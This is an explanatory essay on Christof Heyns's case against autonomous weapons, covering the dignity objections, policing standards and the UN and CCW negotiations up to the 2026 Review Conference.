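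Sharkey also tried a broader definition, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of what people need for a life worthy of human dignity. Autonomous weapons threaten several items on the list, including a life of normal length, freedom of movement and emotional development without constant fear. But so do chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and piloted drones. Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons violate dignity but are not the only weapons that do. She was more convinced by the argument that machines cannot understand human situations well enough to apply the laws of war, and she saw no good reason to expect that they ever would. That argument depends on a prediction about technology, whereas Heyns wanted one that would hold even if the prediction proved wrong.

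The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher rejected Heyns's claim more directly. As Sharkey reports, he thought campaigners stretched the idea of dignity to cover everything they considered immoral. He tied it to a short list of individual rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being used merely as a means to other people's ends. On this view, civilians living in dread of autonomous weapons might suffer enough to lose their dignity, but the dread would come from features such as unpredictability and one-sided use, and a remotely controlled missile can cause it too. Birnbacher did not accept that handing the decision to kill to a machine was demeaning in itself. Saxton, another critic Sharkey discusses, observed that war compromises dignity whenever commanders sacrifice people for military aims, and opposed a ban.

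These criticisms lead to the objection that a shell or missile kills no more gently when a human has launched it. Heyns agreed that the physical death might be identical, but he was concerned with who had decided on it. He compared this to the difference between a good and a bad death, which affects the meaning people attach to a whole life. He added that everyone who knows a machine might one day select them must live with that knowledge. This reply works better for a soldier face to face with an enemy than for someone under artillery fire, who has no chance to plead for mercy even when humans are firing. Heyns admitted that many targets in modern war have no such chance, so he had to rely on the value of a world in which mercy remains possible.

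Another objection is that saving lives also honours human dignity. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in a series of attacks and machines would kill only four. A ban would then lead to six more civilian deaths, while the enemy fighters might die either way. Heyns accepted that a ban could have this effect, but replied that human rights law does not always require the safest option. It forbids torture even when it might reveal the location of a bomb, and it limits mass surveillance even when it might expose a plot.

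The comparison with torture is imperfect. A torturer does something terrible to a prisoner who would otherwise be left alone, but an enemy fighter is a lawful target whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Heyns therefore still had to show that selection by a machine is itself a serious wrong, which Birnbacher denied. Heyns's point about mercy avoids this difficulty because it concerns fighters whom a human would have spared. But it also makes the dispute depend on numbers again, because the answer turns on whether soldiers spare more people than they kill by mistake. Heyns did not estimate either number.

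*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter from a Leiden University thesis, makes a narrower version of the argument. It accepts that machines may be able to follow the rules on fighting, but reserves decisions for humans where complex values conflict. This would allow machines more freedom in simple settings than Heyns did, and it avoids the claim that every death by algorithm is undignified.

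### Why policing is different

Debate about autonomous weapons had focused on war until Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) assessed in detail what they might do if police used them. The report came out at the time of the first multilateral meeting on the weapons, in May 2014, where Heyns spoke. He turned his presentation into an article for Human Rights Quarterly, *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016). He argued that the reasons to reject full autonomy were even stronger in policing than in war, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and the rules on when they may use force require more personal judgement. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement.

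Heyns had set out those rules in his April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council, which compared the laws of 146 countries with international standards. He cited an estimate that police killed 21,000 people in 2011, or about one in 25 violent deaths that year. Many laws allowed officers to shoot to make an arrest or disperse a crowd. Under what Heyns called the "protect life" principle, however, the state may intentionally take a life only to save another. Police must let a fleeing thief who threatens nobody escape if the only alternative is to kill him.

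Consider a man who carries a rifle into a demonstration. In a war, if he belonged to the enemy's armed forces, soldiers could attack him because of his status, even while he was resting. A machine that recognised his uniform and rifle in a place without civilians might satisfy the law. At a demonstration, the rifle alone justifies very little, and the police must apply several tests:

- **Legal basis and purpose.** A published law that meets international standards must authorise the force. The police may not shoot him to break up the march or to punish him for bringing the gun.
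- **Necessity.** They must first try persuasion, a warning or an arrest where possible, and then use no more force than they need. The threat must be immediate, which Heyns described as a matter of seconds, not hours.
- **Proportionality.** Even if shooting him were the only way to take the rifle, they could not do it unless he endangered someone's life or threatened serious injury. If he aims at a marcher and nothing else can stop him, an officer may shoot. If he then lowers the rifle, that permission ends.
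- **Precaution.** Commanders must plan beforehand to avoid such a confrontation, for example by training officers to calm a crowd. In *McCann*, the Gibraltar case, the European Court found such a failure even though it accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they faced a bomb.

The same man may thus be a lawful target at one moment and not the next, although his appearance has hardly changed. A weapon programmed to attack armed people near a crowd would not detect the difference. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* describes this requirement as a duty to "individuate" the use of force, meaning officials must justify it against each person separately.

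A police robot programmed to fire only when someone aims at another person could "shoot second", as Singer put it, but it would still have to tell an attacker from a man aiming at an attacker to save someone else. It also could not easily talk either of them into surrendering. Better technology might solve some of these problems, so Heyns's complete rejection of autonomous police weapons depends on his dignity argument as well as on the legal tests. The dignity argument is more persuasive in policing than in war, because the state owes protection to both the armed man and the people around him.

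### Remote control and "less lethal" weapons

Later in 2014, Heyns's report to the United Nations General Assembly discussed machines that companies were already offering to police and private security firms. A South African company was producing the Skunk, a drone for controlling crowds. An American company was developing a drone that could fire a dart carrying 80,000 volts, and a German company had developed a system that automatically released tear gas if people ignored a warning and moved further into a restricted area.

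Manufacturers often call such weapons "less lethal". Heyns welcomed alternatives that can save lives by replacing firearms, but warned that rubber-coated bullets and tear gas had killed people, especially in confined spaces. The label could also mislead officers into thinking they no longer had to ask how much force was necessary. He decided his own term, "lethal autonomous robotics", had been too narrow because it left out machines that injure or stun.

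Remotely controlled machines raised a separate problem because they usually cannot arrest anyone. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, Heyns told the General Assembly's committee on social and humanitarian affairs that such systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as use minimum force and help people in need. He also thought that sending unmanned machines against striking mineworkers could easily seem like less than human treatment, even if nobody died.

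A commentator for the Future of Life Institute was less concerned about remote control. Like Alston, the commentator thought it left little doubt about who was responsible, and compared police who kill with a bomb carried by a robot to a sniper who pulls a trigger. This argument does not address Heyns's concern that distance may remove the chance to capture someone alive. Heyns did not call for a ban on remote control, but he asked states to consider whether unmanned police weapons were lawful at all, and asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on the subject.

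Campaigners continue to expect autonomous weapons to spread beyond war. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch predicted that governments would use them in law enforcement and border control, according to Common Dreams. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also treats policing as an expected use, which makes human rights law relevant in peacetime as well as in war.

### From argument to standards

Heyns repeated his view in two UN documents on public assemblies. In 2016 he and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and association, presented recommendations on managing demonstrations to the Human Rights Council. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and advised the greatest caution with remotely controlled force. Heyns had drawn the same distinction between autonomous and remotely controlled weapons in 2014.

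The recommendations carried only the authority of the two rapporteurs. In July 2020 the Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 37 on the right of peaceful assembly. Heyns, by then a member, led the drafting as the committee's rapporteur for the comment. The committee stated that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. A general comment does not bind states, but it is the committee's authoritative interpretation of a treaty that does. The prohibition covers only weapons that can apply lethal force, so a machine that released only tear gas would fall under the general rules on minimum force, even though Heyns had earlier warned about less lethal weapons.

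## How states and UN bodies responded, from the 2013 debate to 2026

Heyns's report reached governments as campaigners were organising for a ban. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against fully autonomous weapons. On 23 April 2013, two weeks after the date on Heyns's report, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Nine organisations sat on the campaign's steering committee, and Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator.

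### How campaigners used the report

The coalition wanted a treaty permanently banning the weapons, whereas Heyns had asked for a halt until states agreed on rules. It supported his moratorium as a first step towards the ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013). His report also helped the campaigners by bringing the subject before the Human Rights Council. States respond in public when a special rapporteur presents a report there, so governments had to decide what to say about a subject that many had never addressed.

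On 28 May 2013, two days before the debate, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots briefed 20 journalists and held an event for diplomats, with representatives from 25 countries in the audience. It had also written a synopsis of Heyns's report, which its *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) reprints. The synopsis covers Heyns's objections to the weapons at length and mentions some of their advantages. It omits his views that some uses might be lawful and that states might even have a duty to use robots that followed the law better than soldiers. A diplomat who read only the synopsis would have thought Heyns agreed with the campaign more than he did.

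Human Rights Watch shared Heyns's generous reading of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, calling it in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. But it doubted that the United States would keep holding back if other countries began to deploy them.

Heyns put the weapons on the Council's agenda, but he was only partly responsible for the interest they attracted there. Human Rights Watch had published on the subject before him, the Red Cross had been urging states to consider the issue since 2011, and the campaign had lobbied the diplomats. Later decisions depended even more on others, above all the governments that chose where to continue the discussion.

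### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

The two main accounts of the debate come from campaigners who took part. They agree on the main positions but differ on how many states spoke. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named 20, and listed the European Union and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference separately. The British group Article 36 counted 24 in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

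Pakistan wanted a ban and cited the example of blinding lasers, which states had prohibited by treaty before any army used them in battle. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Brazil said that robots should not make lethal decisions, and Argentina, speaking for Latin American and Caribbean states, feared an arms race. The United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland were willing to continue talking. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, no state opposed further discussion.

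Britain alone rejected both a moratorium and a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 described it as isolated even from close allies. However, the European Union also considered humanitarian law sufficient. The allies differed from Britain mainly in not rejecting Heyns's request outright.

The most consequential suggestion was to change the forum. The European Union wanted to move the discussion to a UN arms control body, and Brazil and France proposed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Human Rights Council can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. Parties to the CCW can adopt binding rules, but only if none of them objects.

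### What became of the recommendations

Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolution on the mandate, told the debate that the 2014 text would include paragraphs on Heyns's recommendations. The Council never called for the moratoria. His other proposals had mixed results:

| What Heyns asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| States should declare national moratoria | No leading military power declared one. |
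| The High Commissioner for Human Rights should convene an expert panel to report within a year | No such panel met. Expert meetings under the CCW took over part of its task. |
| States should be open about how they review new weapons | CCW experts repeated the duty to review weapons in guiding principles of 2019, but states still need not publish the results. |
| States should join an international debate | The General Assembly's disarmament committee considered the weapons in October 2013, and states have discussed them under the CCW since 2014. |
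| Developers of robotic systems should adopt codes of conduct | Some companies set limits, but these could be temporary. Google ruled out work on weapons in 2018 and dropped that commitment in 2025. |

The loss of the panel mattered because the CCW gave the panel's task to government delegations instead of independent specialists. The delegations had no comparable deadline, and their armed forces could continue developing autonomous weapons in the meantime.

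### The CCW talks from 2013 to 2025

The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. One protocol bans blinding lasers, so the treaty offered a precedent for acting early. Its parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, whose cooperation would make any new rules more useful.

In November 2013, less than six months after the Council debate, the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the meeting was to discuss emerging technologies "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". A French ambassador chaired it in May 2014, and Heyns spoke there.

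In his April 2014 report, Heyns welcomed the decision as "an important and serious step forward". But he warned that states were less likely to find a lasting solution if they treated the weapons only as a disarmament issue or only as a human rights issue. Based on the experience with drones, he also saw a danger that governments would use autonomous weapons outside recognised armed conflicts. He therefore asked the Human Rights Council to stay involved and make its views known to the disarmament bodies.

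Experts met again in 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Heyns had also argued that machines cannot be held accountable, but the principles contain no answer to his further question of which person a court could fairly convict.

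By December 2021, most states in the group wanted to negotiate binding rules. The British association UNA-UK reported that a small number, including Britain, the United States, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to block this. The group later received a mandate to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement to UN consultations, describes this as "a carefully crafted formula". The formula allowed supporters of a treaty to regard the elements as a first draft without committing opponents to one.

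The General Assembly offered a way around the veto because it decides by vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A year later, 166 states voted for a second one, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The second resolution arranged consultations in New York for all UN members. The resolutions were not binding, and the Assembly did not start treaty negotiations of its own. The majority instead used it to put pressure on the CCW, where the minority still had a veto. In 2025 the Assembly considered a text urging the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The same year, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

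### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The parties had to decide what to do with it at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the campaigners' count of 98 supporting states. The Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year.

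Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto, according to Politico's reporting, which Stanciuc relays. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain had been the only state to speak against Heyns's proposed moratorium in 2013. Two European diplomats told Politico that South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel now also resisted binding rules, as Britain did. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

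Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the text became weaker during the week:

1. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol".
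3. On Friday, the text called for a "framework protocol" that would mainly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
4. Later versions called for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the result would be binding.
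6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement that the conference failed is partisan, but his account of the wording is consistent with Politico's. The parties agreed to elaborate an instrument under humanitarian law, a group of experts will report in 2028, and the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

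Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" because states could now begin drafting (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The new mandate does go further than the earlier one, which covered only "elements of an instrument" and not an instrument itself. But the experts must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop the work at any stage before 2028 or block the result when the parties decide whether to adopt it.

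### What consensus and humanitarian law left out

Supporters of a treaty had reason to accept these terms. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving Geneva with nothing, and a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the states most able to build the weapons. But consensus lets those powers take part without accepting any limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. States had already written bans outside the CCW on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty.

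Choosing the CCW also narrowed the subject. The CCW regulates weapons in armed conflict, but not in riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of it. A rule adopted there might restrict an autonomous weapon in a civil war, but would not protect demonstrators if police used the same weapon against them. The states that objected to discussing weapons in a human rights body therefore moved the talks to a forum where Heyns's strongest argument, which concerned policing, was largely irrelevant.

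Even in war, humanitarian law covers only some of Heyns's concerns. Under that law, the main reason for people to control a weapon is to help distinguish civilians from fighters and limit civilian harm. That reason would disappear if a machine could do both reliably by itself, which is the situation Heyns's dignity argument was meant to address. Humanitarian law also does not address whether the weapons would make governments more willing to start wars, since it applies only once fighting has begun.

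### The human rights route and General Comment 36

The Human Rights Council continued to do some work on the subject. In October 2022 it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the human rights effects of new military technologies. Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council adopted its first resolution on AI, which warned of the threats from AI systems. Neither step amounted to the moratorium Heyns had requested.

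In October 2018 the Human Rights Committee adopted General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life in article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 65 requires states to consider the effect on that right whenever they develop, buy, sell or use weapons. It gives the example of autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", which raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use.

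The committee concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless "it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other relevant international law. This standard applies in war and peace, so it covers the police robots that the CCW leaves out.

Like Heyns's moratorium, the test places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. But paragraph 65 lets a single state proceed without waiting for an international framework, once someone has established that the use is lawful. It does not specify who must establish this or how. If the state's own lawyers can do it, the test adds little to the national weapons reviews that Heyns considered too secretive. The committee also referred to development, an earlier stage than the testing and production on Heyns's list. A state can hardly prove that a weapon will be lawful before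 developing it, so the most workable reading is that a state may develop a weapon to assess it, but may not put it into operation until it passes.

Paragraph 65 also does not adopt Heyns's 2017 argument that killing by machine is always arbitrary. A government could try to satisfy the paragraph's test by showing that its weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters and that named officers answer for its use. Under Heyns's argument, a fully autonomous weapon would fail whatever the government showed. The paragraph's mention of compassion and judgement leaves some room for his view.

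Heyns's influence on the paragraph is hard to isolate. The committee had started work on the comment in 2015, two years before he joined. Nigel Rodley and Yuval Shany led the drafting, and Shany continued after Rodley died in 2017. Heyns took part in the later stages as one of 18 members. He had raised the concerns about judgement and responsibility in 2013, but by the time the committee wrote the comment, many others had raised them too. His role was clearer in General Comment 37 on assemblies, whose drafting he led.

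The comment reaches further than the CCW's principles in one respect, because paragraph 63 extends a state's duties to people abroad whose right to life its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. A state can therefore owe people protection without holding them in custody or occupying their territory, which answers the question of distance Heyns had encountered with drones. The United States, however, has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply to its conduct abroad, and China has signed but not ratified it. The committee can question states that have ratified the Covenant about their weapons when it reviews their records, but it cannot order them to stop a programme.

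### The mandate after Heyns

Agnès Callamard succeeded Heyns as special rapporteur in 2016. Her best-known investigation was into the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. She concluded in 2019 that the Saudi state was responsible.

Callamard came closest to Heyns's subject in her 2020 report on targeted killings with armed drones. She warned of a "second drone age", in which many more states and armed groups would have such drones. She examined the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport in January 2020 and found it unlawful, because the United States had not shown that he posed an imminent threat. Officials had chosen that target and would have had to justify their choice, so her report continued Alston's and Heyns's work on drones more than Heyns's work on machines that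 select targets themselves.

Morris Tidball-Binz, a Chilean forensic doctor, became special rapporteur in 2021. His main reports from 2022 to 2024 covered deaths in prison, the killing of women because of their gender, the treatment of the dead, and how states investigate suspicious deaths. Heyns had also worked on investigations, overseeing the 2016 revision of the Minnesota Protocol, the UN's manual for investigating potentially unlawful deaths. The protocol calls for inquiries to identify everyone responsible for a death. To do that after an attack by an autonomous weapon, investigators would need to examine the machine's records as well as the victim's body.
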